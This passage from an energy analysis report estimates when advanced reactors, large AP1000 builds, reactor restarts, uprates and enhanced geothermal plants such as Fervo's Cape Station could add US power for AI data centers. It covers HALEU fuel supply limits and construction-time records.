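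### The shortage of HALEU

Existing US reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%. Natrium, like many advanced reactors, needs HALEU, uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. The extra enrichment lets a small reactor run longer between refuelings. When TerraPower chose its design, the only commercial supplier of HALEU in the metal form Natrium needs was a Russian state company. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, told Power Magazine that the company decided not to use Russian fuel after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

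The main US producer of HALEU is Centrus Energy, which runs a small enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio, for the Department of Energy. It had delivered just over 920 kg by mid-2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus reaches HALEU production milestone*, and then continued at 900 kg a year, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion*.

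In 2026 Centrus reported that it had produced more than 1,900 kg of HALEU in total. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) questions whether the company had made another 1,000 kg since June 2025. That increase is plausible, since 13 months at 900 kg a year would add 975 kg.

How much does one Natrium need? A rough estimate is possible from the physics. Fissioning about one gram of fuel releases one megawatt-day of heat. The reactor produces 840 MW of heat, and PacifiCorp, the utility that plans to own the plant, has assumed that it will run at 92.5% of its capacity. Hence:

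840 MW × 365 days × 0.925 = about 284,000 megawatt-days, or 284 kg of fuel fissioned each year.

Operators of this type of reactor generally remove metal fuel when about 10–15% of it has fissioned. One Natrium would then need 1.9–2.8 metric tons of new fuel a year, two to three times what Centrus makes. The first core needs much more because operators have to fill the whole reactor at once. If it holds five years' worth of fuel, it needs 9–14 metric tons, more than ten years of Centrus's current output. Other developers need HALEU too. In 2025 the government promised some of its supply to eight recipients, including TerraPower and X-energy's fuel subsidiary, according to Nuclear News' *Kairos Power finalizes contract on HALEU for Hermes*.

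TerraPower is relying mainly on a plant that ASP Isotopes plans to build in South Africa for its HALEU. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower and ASP Isotopes agree on loan and HALEU supply terms*, the plant would make about 15 tons a year, starting in 2027, if ASP Isotopes got its permits and more funding. One contract covers Kemmerer's first core, and another covers up to 150 tons between 2028 and 2037, an average of up to 15 tons a year.

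At that rate, the plant could supply the first core in about a year. But ASP Isotopes hasn't yet shown that it can enrich uranium on this scale. Its first laser enrichment facility, in Pretoria, was refining ytterbium for cancer treatment, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *QLE targets European HALEU supply*. Levesque says that TerraPower examined the technology carefully and that the supplier will meet its schedule. TerraPower also lent the company money for the plant, so it shares the risk that the process won't work.

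After enrichment, a Framatome plant in Washington state has to turn the uranium into metal, and a factory in North Carolina then has to make the metal into fuel assemblies. Framatome produced its first pieces of uranium metal in November 2025, on a pilot line designed to use natural or depleted uranium. The fuel has to pass through both plants before 2030, so starting South African production in 2029 instead of 2027 would probably delay Kemmerer even if construction went perfectly.

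More US supply is coming, though probably not soon enough to replace the South African plant for the first core. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded three enrichment companies $900 million each, Nuclear News (2026) reported. Centrus plans to use its award to expand to 12 tons of HALEU a year, enough to refuel four to six Natriums if they received all of it. The department can also dilute highly enriched uranium from the weapons program, which may be TerraPower's best backup. X-energy has signed enrichment contracts with Centrus and another US company, General Matter.

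### Long Mott, Clinch River and Hermes 2

The Long Mott plant in Seadrift, Texas, has a permit, but its developers have not yet decided to build it. It would have four helium-cooled X-energy reactors of 80 MW each and would supply a Dow chemical factory with electricity and steam. The original plan under the federal program was to have the project running in 2027 or 2028 at a site in Washington state. According to Power Magazine, it moved to Texas in 2023 when Dow became the customer, and in early 2025 a Dow manager suggested it would be running in 2031 or 2032.

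In June 2025 Dow said it didn't expect to make a final investment decision before 2028. The construction permit came earlier than X-energy expected, but it doesn't seem to have changed Dow's timing much. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow is expected to consider a preliminary decision in 2027 and that the plant could start up in the early 2030s. An extra $1 billion from the Department of Energy, which private money must match, may make Dow more likely to approve the plant.

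Suppose Dow approves the plant in January 2028 and crews pour the first nuclear concrete six months later. If they match the 36 months that TerraPower allows between first concrete and fuel loading, and testing takes up to a year, Long Mott would open between mid-2031 and mid-2032. A decision at the end of 2028 would push that to 2032–33. The plant would add little power for data centers, because Dow wants it to replace the factory's old power equipment.

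TVA, the federally owned utility, has chosen a more conventional design for its Clinch River site in Tennessee. It applied in May 2025 for a permit to build one BWRX-300, a 300 MW reactor from GE Vernova and Hitachi, and the NRC planned to finish its review by December 2026. TVA aimed to start running the reactor in the early 2030s. The reactor boils ordinary water and uses uranium enriched to less than 5%, so it doesn't need HALEU. TVA can also learn from Ontario's publicly owned power company, which is already building the same model and planned to finish it by the end of 2030.

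Kairos Power has the earliest target of the four developers. It expects to complete Hermes 2, a molten-salt-cooled reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by 2030, according to *US cost-sharing thrusts next-gen nuclear into construction phase* (Shenk, 2026). The NRC granted the reactor's permit in November 2024, and Kairos broke ground 17 months later, in April 2026. Under an agreement with Google, Hermes 2 will send 50 MW to TVA's grid.

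Kairos has some advantages. Its reactor is small, it makes many of the parts itself, and it is preparing a smaller test reactor, Hermes, that will produce heat but no electricity. But meeting the 2030 date leaves only four years for construction, an operating license, fuel loading and tests of a coolant that no commercial power plant uses.

### What the criticality tests show

The Department of Energy can authorize some test reactors without an NRC license. In 2025 the Trump administration used this authority to start a pilot program that aimed to bring at least three reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. Test reactors in the program reached criticality during 2026, but this does not mean that new nuclear power has arrived years early.

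A reactor is critical when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. This can happen while the reactor produces only a few watts. The test confirms that the developer obtained fuel, arranged it correctly and predicted how the neutrons would behave well enough to control the reaction. It is also evidence that the department and a small company can get a simple reactor approved and built quickly, which many people doubted.

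In a power plant, the coolant must carry away millions of watts of heat, the materials must survive years of radiation and high temperatures, and the turbine must run for months at a time. A low-power test provides almost no evidence about any of these, or about what a commercial plant would cost. A developer who wants to sell electricity commercially generally still needs the NRC's approval, though test data should help.

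Criticality is not evidence that a reactor has generated electricity. A forecaster should count a test reactor as power supply only when its developer reports net electrical output, in kilowatts, over a sustained run. The developer should also report where the power went, because lighting a few lamps in a brief demonstration falls well short of supplying a customer under contract.

### What technology companies have bought

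Technology companies have announced deals for several gigawatts of advanced reactors, but most of that capacity is optional. Meta's agreement with TerraPower, announced in January 2026, is the clearest example. Meta agreed to fund the development of two Natrium units, with a combined capacity of 690 MW, and obtained rights to power from six more. Shenk describes this as a deal for eight units, while Power Magazine says "up to eight".

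The table lists the main deals by the earliest date for first power, using the terms the companies announced.

| Buyer and developer | Earliest power | Commitment | Options and later plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos | 2030 | 50 MW through TVA, under construction | 500 MW in total by 2035 |
| Meta and Oklo, Ohio | 2030 | Prepayment to support the first phase | Up to 1.2 GW by 2034 |
| Meta and TerraPower | 2032 | Development funding for 690 MW | Rights to 2.1 GW more by 2035 |
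| Amazon and X-energy, Washington state | Early 2030s | Investment and design work for 320 MW | Up to 960 MW at the site |
| Sabey Data Centers and TerraPower | No date | None | Agreement to explore sites |

Only Google's 50 MW comes from a plant under construction. Meta has committed money to TerraPower, but that money pays for development, and a company can fund development and later decide not to build. These deals are closer to a turbine slot reservation than to a firm turbine order.

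Amazon's project, a plant called Cascade, is at an early stage. X-energy chose Fluor to help design it in November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *X-energy selects Fluor for second Xe-100 project*, 2026) and expects to apply for a construction permit in the first half of 2027. If the NRC takes two months to accept the application and 18 to review it, the permit would arrive between September 2028 and February 2029. With 36 months from concrete to fuel and up to a year of testing, Cascade could then open between late 2031 and early 2033. This assumes that Amazon and its partners are ready to build on the day the permit arrives, and Dow's experience suggests that they might not be.

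TerraPower would have to move just as fast on the Meta units. To open at the end of 2032, they would need fuel by about the end of 2031 and nuclear concrete by the end of 2028. To meet those dates, TerraPower would have to apply for a permit by about April 2027. In July 2026 Wilson still listed a report on a two-unit design among the documents TerraPower planned to submit to the NRC.

Adding up the plants with named sites and the first two Meta units gives the following upper limits for the end of each year, if the developers meet their targets.

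| Plant | Capacity | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 | 50 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Kemmerer | 345 MW | 0 | 345 MW |
| Long Mott | 320 MW | 0 | 320 MW |
| Clinch River | 300 MW | 0 | 300 MW |
| Cascade, first four reactors | 320 MW | 0 | 320 MW |
| First two Meta Natriums | 690 MW | 0 | 690 MW |
| Total | 2,025 MW | 50 MW | 2,025 MW |

The total for 2030 is a thousandth of the 50 GW of US AI capacity that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for that year, and it could easily be zero. Oklo's first phase would add to the total if it opened on its earliest date, but the table excludes it because that date is so uncertain. The 2035 total of 2 GW is about the capacity of one of the largest AI campuses now planned.

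If customers took up every option and later phase in the table of deals by 2035, the total would rise to about 6.4 GW. GE Vernova now aims to produce that much gas turbine capacity in about four months. X-energy has also said it will soon announce a 1 GW project with a utility it hasn't named. With more reactors, HALEU supply would become a bigger constraint. By the estimate above, eight Meta reactors alone would need 15–23 tons a year for refueling, at least as much as the planned South African plant would produce. Their first cores would need another 70–115 tons.

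### Whether factories can make reactors faster

Developers don't dispute that the first plants are slow, but they argue that later ones will be much faster because factories can make the same parts repeatedly and crews can follow the same plan at each site. Yurman reports TerraPower's claim that Natrium needs half as much concrete, steel and labor as a conventional reactor of similar size. Kairos is building its own factories for components and coolant salt to avoid waiting for outside suppliers. X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, says the company can reuse its regulatory approach from Long Mott for its other customers.

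That argument is strongest for licensing. The NRC has already examined each basic design, so a second application can reuse much of the first. The argument also makes sense for equipment, because a forge that has made one reactor vessel should make the next with fewer mistakes. Small units also let a developer gain experience sooner than a few very large ones would.

But James Richards of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, told Shenk that developers still have to show they can control schedules and costs. He added that their suppliers are doing new things too. Madeline Cohn of the EFI Foundation, an energy research group, pointed out in another of Shenk's interviews that the new designs need different materials, construction methods and skills. The last two large US reactors opened seven years late, even though their builders used a water-cooled design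 and familiar fuel.

Timing is also a problem, because a factory needs a long run of orders to pay for itself, while cautious customers want to see a working plant before they order. Meta has partly solved this by funding two reactors in advance, but crews would have to start building them in 2028, about two years before TerraPower loads fuel at Kemmerer. The crews could learn from Kemmerer's early construction, but if its pumps or heat exchangers failed during testing, parts of the same design might already be on their way to the next site.

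Building more reactors also lowers costs slowly. If each doubling in the number of reactors cut the cost by 10%, the eighth reactor, after three doublings, would cost 73% as much as the first (0.9³). Starting from Kemmerer's $11,600 per kilowatt, that is about $8,500, nearly three times Noble's recent figure for gas. At 20% per doubling, the eighth would cost about $5,900. Buyers might well accept the higher price because a reactor emits no carbon dioxide and its fuel may be cheaper, but these reactors are not a quick or cheap source of power before 2035.

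Hyundai's agreement with TerraPower could provide the first real test of the developers' claims. A builder that guarantees the price and completion date loses money if the plant runs late, so it has a strong reason to check whether 36 months is realistic. If Hyundai signs a binding contract on those terms for a particular site, the contract will be better evidence of how long later Natrium plants will take to build than any target date TerraPower has announced.

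## Large reactors and restarts: how long nuclear projects have taken

TerraPower plans to be ready for fuel 36 months after the first nuclear concrete, which would be very fast by the standard of large reactors. The quickest of ten large reactors that joined the grid in 2024 and 2025 took 61 months from first concrete to first power. Builders have finished hundreds of large reactors, so forecasters can compare a developer's target with past construction times.

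### Construction times

Reactor construction times normally run from the first nuclear concrete to grid connection, so they exclude licensing, site preparation and the last few months of testing.

The median construction time for all the reactors in the world that had started up by March 2023 was 6.3 years, according to RPMA Networks, which seems to count up to commercial operation. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in Japan took a little over three years in the 1990s, while Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee took about 43, including two decades when work had stopped. US reactors that opened in the early 1970s had usually taken five to seven years. Many that opened in the late 1980s had taken ten or more, after high interest rates made construction harder to finance and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to new safety rules.

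Here are the ten recent reactors:

| Reactor | Country | First nuclear concrete | Grid connection | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou 1 | China | October 2019 | November 2024 | 5.1 |
| Zhangzhou 2 | China | September 2020 | November 2025 | 5.2 |
| Guohe One 1 | China | June 2019 | October 2024 | 5.4 |
| Fangchenggang 4 | China | December 2016 | April 2024 | 7.3 |
| Kursk II-1 | Russia | April 2018 | December 2025 | 7.7 |
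| Barakah 4 | United Arab Emirates | July 2015 | March 2024 | 8.7 |
| Vogtle 4 | United States | November 2013 | March 2024 | 10.3 |
| Kakrapar 4 | India | November 2010 | February 2024 | 13.2 |
| Rajasthan 7 | India | July 2011 | March 2025 | 13.6 |
| Flamanville 3 | France | December 2007 | December 2024 | 17.1 |

The median construction time for the ten reactors is 8.2 years. It is 5.3 years for the four Chinese reactors and 11.8 years for the other six. The seven that started up in 2024 took an average of 9.6 years, which matches the figure from WISE International (2025), an anti-nuclear group. The 2025 group may be missing a reactor. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) counts three grid connections that year, but *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) counts four, including a second in China. If the extra reactor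 took five or six years to build, the overall median would fall to 7.7 years.

Results over longer periods are similar. Statista's *Construction time for nuclear reactors worldwide* gives a mean of about ten years for 2014–2023. A few extreme cases, such as Watts Bar 2, raise that mean above the time a typical reactor took.

Very few of these projects provide evidence about American builders, and none of the reactors now under construction is a large one in the United States. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 94% of the reactors that started construction in the past decade have Chinese or Russian designs. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports that China alone has 37 reactors under construction, with a capacity of about 42 GW. That is about half of the 82 GW under construction worldwide, of which the industry expects 54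 GW to be running by 2030, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026).

### Vogtle 3 and 4

US companies have started and finished only two large reactors in recent decades, both at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. They are AP1000s, a water-cooled Westinghouse design that produces about 1.1 GW.

| Milestone | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
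|---|---|---|
| First nuclear concrete | March 2013 | November 2013 |
| Original target for commercial operation | April 2016 | April 2017 |
| Target set in 2017 | November 2021 | November 2022 |
| Grid connection | April 2023 | March 2024 |
| Commercial operation | July 2023 | April 2024 |

The owners expected to pay about $14 billion and ended up paying more than $35 billion, including financing. That is about $16,000 per kilowatt.

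Work at Vogtle began before Westinghouse had finished the detailed design. Building large sections of the plant in factories was supposed to save time, but many arrived late or needed repairs. Westinghouse had promised a largely fixed price, and its losses pushed it into bankruptcy in March 2017. The utility then took over management of the project and hired Bechtel to finish construction. In 2021 crews had to redo some of the electrical work on Vogtle 3.

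Energy Secretary Chris Wright blames the delays on bad planning, supply chain problems and the COVID-19 pandemic (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*). The pandemic can explain less than a quarter of Vogtle 3's delay, even if it caused all of the slip after the start of 2020. At that point the reactor was already due in November 2021, more than five and a half years late, and it opened 20 months after that date.

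### Why China builds faster

Vogtle 3 took 121 months from first concrete to grid connection, almost five years longer than Zhangzhou 2, which took 62. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's shorter times to building standard designs repeatedly. The record of the AP1000, the design used at Vogtle 3, supports this. China built the world's first AP1000, Sanmen 1, in 110 months, from April 2009 to June 2018, only 11 months faster than Vogtle 3. On that comparison, the design being new accounts for about four of the five years.

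Build times for the EPR, a large European reactor, have differed widely between countries. Flamanville 3 in France took 205 months, while China built an EPR at Taishan in 103 months, eight and a half years less. Taishan's builders could learn from the French project, which had started two years earlier, but that can't explain most of the difference. France had not started a new reactor for years before Flamanville, and its contractors had lost much of their experience with nuclear-grade concrete and welding.

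The two comparisons suggest that a new design can add about four years even for an experienced industry, and that inexperience can add from one year to more than eight. Two comparisons are too few to firmly separate the effects of design and inexperience. Faults in Sanmen's US-designed coolant pumps also held up the project, so some of its delay had little to do with Chinese crews.

Standing crews and suppliers matter because workers who have just finished one reactor can move to the next. China started nine reactors in 2025. Crews at Vogtle learned a good deal about testing, and the time from criticality to commercial operation fell from almost five months for Vogtle 3 to two and a half for Vogtle 4. But Vogtle 4 was no faster overall, and most of the workforce left when it was finished because no other US project was ready to hire them.

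The effect of regulation is harder to isolate. The NRC took almost four years to license Vogtle, but the 121 months don't include that time because they start at the first nuclear concrete. During construction and startup, the NRC approved nearly 200 changes to the license, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). People who want lighter regulation can cite those changes as evidence that the rules were too rigid, though a builder with a finished design would have needed fewer of them. In October 2026 the NRC added the changes to the standard AP1000 design, so the next builder won't have to request most of them again. The renewed certification doesn't approve any site or construction.

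Financing probably explains more of the gap in cost between Chinese and US reactors than the gap in construction time. Chinese builders are state-owned and borrow cheaply from state banks, whereas a US utility may pay billions in interest during a ten-year build. Financial problems can still stop a project, however. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina, who were building two AP1000s at the same time as Vogtle, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Construction-time statistics leave out such projects because they cover only completed reactors.

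### Plans for new large US reactors

The Trump administration wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. In June 2026 the Department of Energy offered $17.5 billion in conditional loans for up to ten AP1000 reactors, two at each of five sites. Westinghouse has letters of intent from seven possible partners that have sites, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026).

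The loans pay for parts that take years to make, such as reactor vessels and turbines, but not for construction. Each two-reactor project can borrow $3.5 billion once Westinghouse and its partner have committed $1 billion of their own. The combined $4.5 billion would cover about a fifth of the project's cost at the price the government has since suggested for another group of reactors.

World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) describes the other plan, a $120 billion framework with South Korea for six AP1000s and two Korean APR1400s. Of that, $100 billion is for construction and $20 billion is for overruns. The eight reactors would have a capacity of about 9.4 GW, so construction would cost roughly $10,600 per kilowatt. This excludes interest, so it isn't directly comparable with Vogtle's $16,000. The two governments want to transfer $10 billion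 by the end of 2026 to buy parts, but they have not said where the reactors will go.

A forecaster shouldn't add these plans together, because both count toward the same goal of ten reactors. Private proposals may overlap with them too. In October, a developer called The Nuclear Company proposed a campus in Kentucky with up to six AP1000s, totaling up to 6.6 GW (Patel, 2026, *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*).

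Officials expect the first power in the mid-2030s. Suppose a developer chooses a site in early 2027, applies for a license a year later and gets it 18 months after that, in mid-2029. Crews could then pour the first nuclear concrete around January 2030. The table shows when the reactor would join the grid at different construction speeds.

| Construction time | Based on | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|
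| 62 months | Zhangzhou 2 | March 2035 |
| 85 months | Vogtle 3, less three years | February 2037 |
| 121 months | Vogtle 3 | February 2040 |
| 141 months | Median outside China, 2024–25 | October 2041 |

The three-year saving is the most that Westinghouse and the department expect from buying parts early. Some of that saving might come before the first concrete is poured, and construction would then take longer than 85 months. The AP1000 is no longer a new design and Vogtle's mistakes are well known, so a well-run project would probably not take the full 121 months again. But it is unlikely to match the speed of an experienced Chinese crew on the first attempt. The earliest realistic date for a reactor on a new site is therefore about 2035, and 2037 or later is more likely.

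V.C. Summer might be quicker because its two reactors are partly built. The state utility Santee Cooper agreed in December 2025 to study finishing them with Brookfield, which co-owns Westinghouse. If the companies decided to go ahead at the end of 2027 and needed six years to finish the first reactor, it could start operating around the end of 2033. Inspectors would have to confirm that concrete and equipment left for a decade are still sound.

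### Restarting closed reactors

Restarting a closed plant is the fastest way to add nuclear power at gigawatt scale, because the reactor building, cooling system and turbine already exist. The owner has to inspect and repair them, hire and train operators, buy fuel and persuade the NRC to let the plant run again. The owners of three US plants are trying this.

| Plant | Capacity | Closed | Restart announced | First target | Current target | Main buyers |
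|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | 2022 | End of 2025 | None from the owner | Rural electricity cooperatives |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | September 2024 | 2028 | 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | October 2025 | Early 2029 | Early 2029 | Google |

Palisades is the restart project furthest along, and it is already about a year late. Its owner, Holtec, bought the plant to dismantle it and removed the fuel within weeks, then decided to restart it instead. Inspectors later found corrosion in many of the thin tubes that carry heat from the reactor's water to the steam system, and Holtec had to repair them.

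Fuel loading began at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September when a fuel assembly tilted after a crane released it. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. By November 30 the reactor had all 204 assemblies and was in "cold shutdown", with its water below 93°C and at atmospheric pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

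Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems, heat the plant to normal operating conditions, reach criticality, connect the generator to the grid and raise its output in stages. In October, Wright hoped for a restart by the end of November and predicted one by the end of the year (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). The November date has passed. With so many steps left, full power looks more likely in early 2027, even if the reactor starts up in December.

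Constellation announced the restart of Crane, formerly Three Mile Island 1, with a 20-year Microsoft contract and a 2028 target. It now says the plant is on track to restart in 2027, ahead of schedule. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) puts the restart in late 2027. The government finished its environmental review in September 2026, but Constellation also needs the NRC to approve an exemption and three license changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

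Crane's grid connection could have been a problem because other projects had joined the queue after the plant closed. *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from another of its plants. An owner with no other plant's rights to transfer might wait longer.

The Duane Arnold restart has had less time to fall behind schedule. NextEra, the plant's owner, has a 25-year contract with Google and a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion, and Iowa's utility regulator approved the project in June 2026 (World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026)). The NRC has not yet approved it (Stan's *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (2026)).

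Crane and Duane Arnold will each take a little over three years from announcement to producing power if they meet their targets. Palisades has already taken more than four. Even four years is shorter than the wait for a new heavy-duty gas turbine ordered today.

The three plants total 2,255 MW. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* presents all of it as power for AI, but cooperatives that serve homes, farms and businesses have bought Palisades' output. Microsoft and Google account for at most 1,450 MW, roughly half of what the planned Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would need.

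Probably no closed US reactors beyond these three could realistically be restarted. Owners closed seven between 2018 and 2022, including these three. The other four are Oyster Creek in New Jersey, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and two at Indian Point in New York, with a combined capacity of about 3.3 GW. Holtec owns all four and has been dismantling them, so restarting one would be closer to rebuilding it. Reactors that closed earlier are generally in worse condition or already gone. Even restarting all seven would add only about 5.6 GW.

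### More power from running reactors

An owner can also raise the output of an operating reactor, which the industry calls an uprate. Better instruments can add up to about 2% by measuring the reactor's heat more precisely, which lets operators run closer to the licensed limit. Larger increases, up to 20%, usually require new turbines, generators or pumps and a new safety analysis. Crews install most of this equipment while the plant is shut for refueling, normally every 18 to 24 months, so a late delivery can delay the extra power by up to two years.

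In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year contract with Constellation that supports 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors in PJM's region, according to *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the price at $4.3 billion. The uprates average about 81 MW per reactor and cost about $4,800 per kilowatt, less than a third of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt.

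If each of the 94 operating US reactors could add 81 MW, the total would be 7.6 GW. The real figure is lower because owners have already added about 8 GW since the 1970s and used up many of the cheap opportunities. The administration's target is 5 GW by 2030. Meeting that target and completing all three restarts would provide about 7.3 GW by then. If AI companies got all of it, that would be 15% of the 50 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for US AI data centers.

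Technology companies' nuclear contracts can make the total look much larger. Couture and van de Wiel list up to 6.6 GW for Meta and a 1.9 GW purchase by Amazon from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Susquehanna has been running since the 1980s, so Amazon's contract changes who gets its electricity without adding any. About 4 GW of Meta's total is for the unbuilt TerraPower and Oklo reactors, and most of the other 2.6 GW comes from plants that are already running. A contract with a running plant can let a data center open sooner, but the grid then needs another source of power for the plant's previous customers.

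## Enhanced geothermal: from exploration well to power

A new geothermal plant adds electricity to the grid, unlike a contract to buy power from a reactor that is already running. Enhanced geothermal plants draw heat from rock that crews have drilled and fractured so that water can flow through it. The first utility-scale plant of this kind, Cape Station in Utah, entered commercial operation on September 30, 2026. So far it has one 33 MW unit, about 1% of what Microsoft's planned Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would need. Its owner, Fervo Energy of Houston, aims to have 1.1 GW running by 2030.

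### How enhanced geothermal works

Rock gets hotter with depth almost everywhere, but a conventional geothermal plant also needs underground water and natural cracks that let it flow. Popular Science's *An American start-up claims it just set a geothermal energy record* notes that these requirements have largely limited geothermal power to areas such as Nevada's Great Basin. An enhanced plant needs only hot rock within reach of a drilling rig and enough water to circulate through it.

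The developer first surveys the area and drills a vertical well to measure the temperature. It then drills an injection well and a production well side by side. Both go straight down for a mile or more, then turn sideways through the hot rock. Crews pump in water at high pressure to open cracks between the wells. Once the plant is running, pumps send cool water down the injection well. The water picks up heat as it moves through the cracks and comes back up the production well.

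At the surface, the hot water flows through a heat exchanger, where it boils a second fluid with a lower boiling point, and then goes back underground. The second fluid's vapor spins a turbine, and fans cool it back into a liquid to be used again. Engineers call this closed loop an organic Rankine cycle.

Two features of the process affect how much power a customer gets. The pumps use some of the plant's electricity, so its net output, which is what it can sell, is lower than its gross output. The fans also work less well in hot weather. EIA lists Cape Station's first unit at 33 MW in winter but 30 MW in summer, according to Barnard (2026), in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*

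Some companies instead circulate fluid through a sealed loop, so it never touches the rock. This avoids fracturing the rock and losing water, but heat can reach the fluid only through the wall of the well. In a 30-day test reported by the California Energy Commission (2026), such a system collected about 9 MW of heat at peak flow, enough for roughly 1.1 MW of gross electric power. One production well at Cape Station produced over 10 MW in a test of the same length. At 1.1 MW per well, a 100 MW sealed-loop plant would need about 90 wells.

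### How long each step takes

EnergyCapitalHTX reports that Fervo began drilling at Cape Station in June 2023, so the first unit took 39 months from first drilling to commercial operation. That is a year and a half shorter than the wait for a new heavy-duty gas turbine. But Fervo had an unusual advantage, because the site is next to Utah FORGE, a federal research project that had already spent years studying the same kind of rock.

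The longest step was building and commissioning the surface power plant, which Fervo Energy says took 23 months. Fervo drilled later wells at the same time. The company expects to build later units in 18 months.

Permits used to take much longer. A geothermal project on federal land could need up to six environmental reviews, and whole projects often took seven to ten years. In 2024 and 2025 the Bureau of Land Management, which controls much of the land in the western states, exempted some exploration wells from a full review. In April 2025 the Interior Department, which oversees the bureau, introduced emergency procedures that aim to finish an ordinary environmental assessment in about 14 days and a full impact statement in about 28.

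Permits are no longer the main constraint at Cape Station. The bureau approved up to 2 GW there in October 2024, about 60 times what is now running. Other sites are at a much earlier stage. Fervo Energy's August filing, *Form 8-K* (2026), lists 400 MW at another site where the company has finished geological surveys and obtained permits for test wells. The company planned to start test drilling there in the last quarter of 2026. If a new site also takes 39 months from the first well, drilling that starts in December 2026 would lead to commercial operation in March 2030.

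Transmission may take longest of all. Good geothermal sites are often far from cities and large power lines. *Fervo Energy faces transmission constraints in the West, analysts say* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Fervo's management has named transmission as a risk and suggested on-site power as a possible solution. Heatmap's *Geothermal Insiders Unpack the Fervo Short* (2026) reports that in August Fervo warned investors about conditions on its transmission partners' lines in 2027, which "may result in Fervo being curtailed for a period of time". A curtailed plant has to cut its output even if its wells and turbines are working.

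### Project Red, the Nevada pilot

Fervo's first project, Project Red in northern Nevada, has one pair of horizontal wells that supply hot water to an older geothermal plant. In a 30-day test in 2023, the wells delivered 63 liters of water a second, enough for 3.5 MW of electricity, according to the American Public Power Association. The horizontal sections were about 1 km long, and the temperature reached 191°C.

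The 3.5 MW that news reports still give as the project's output was a peak from a 30-day test. Barnard reports that Fervo's own estimate averages 2.1 MW gross and about 1.4 MW net over more than 614 days of production, so the long-run net figure is about 40% of the test figure. The difference matters for Cape Station too, because most of the public evidence about how much its wells can produce comes from another 30-day test.

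Fervo says the wells were available 98.4% of the time, but that figure excludes long outages caused by surface equipment and the grid. Barnard found that Nevada's records show no production for the five months from December 2024 to April 2025. Whatever the cause, a data center would have been without that power.

### Cape Station's record

Fervo has roughly kept to the dates it gave for Cape Station in 2024, while adding to the size of the project.

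| Date of statement | First phase | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 70 MW by 2026 | 400 MW in total by 2028 |
| April 2025 | First deliveries to Shell in 2026 | Total raised to 500 MW |
| March 2026 | First power in 2026, about 100 MW by early 2027 | 500 MW in total |
| August 2026 | First unit at full output by year-end, two more starting in early 2027 | 400 MW more in 2028 |
| October 2026 | First unit running, two more due by January 1, 2027 | 400 MW more in 2028 |

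The first unit sent power to the grid on September 24 and entered commercial operation six days later. Fervo calls this "ahead of schedule", but it was only one day before the date in its contract. The 2024 plan was for 70 MW by 2026, and by early December Fervo had less than half of that running. If the other two units open on January 1, the phase will be larger than planned and barely late. By comparison, TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor project has already slipped by three years.

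Evidence from outside the company confirms that the plant works, but not yet that it runs steadily. Barnard reports that EIA recorded 726 MWh of net generation for September. The unit would produce that in 22 hours at 33 MW, so it can have reached that output only briefly in the six or seven days after it connected. Its average over those days was about 4.5 MW, which is normal during testing. EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026) says Fervo expects its first full quarter of revenue from the plant in October–December. Running at 33 MW throughout those three months would produce about 73,000 MWh, and EIA's figures will show how close the unit came.

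None of this first power goes to a new AI data center. Shell, the first buyer, planned to sell its 31 MW to retail customers. The largest buyer of the first 500 MW is Southern California Edison, a utility that agreed in 2024 to buy 320 MW, according to the oil industry magazine JPT.

### Drilling times and a worked example

Fervo's first horizontal well at Project Red, in 2022, took about 70 days to drill. By early 2024, its fastest well at Cape Station had taken 21 days, although the wells there were hotter and more than 600 meters deeper, according to Fervo Energy (2024). The cost of a well fell from $9.4 million to $4.8 million over the first four horizontal wells, an average drop of about 29% each time the number of wells doubled.

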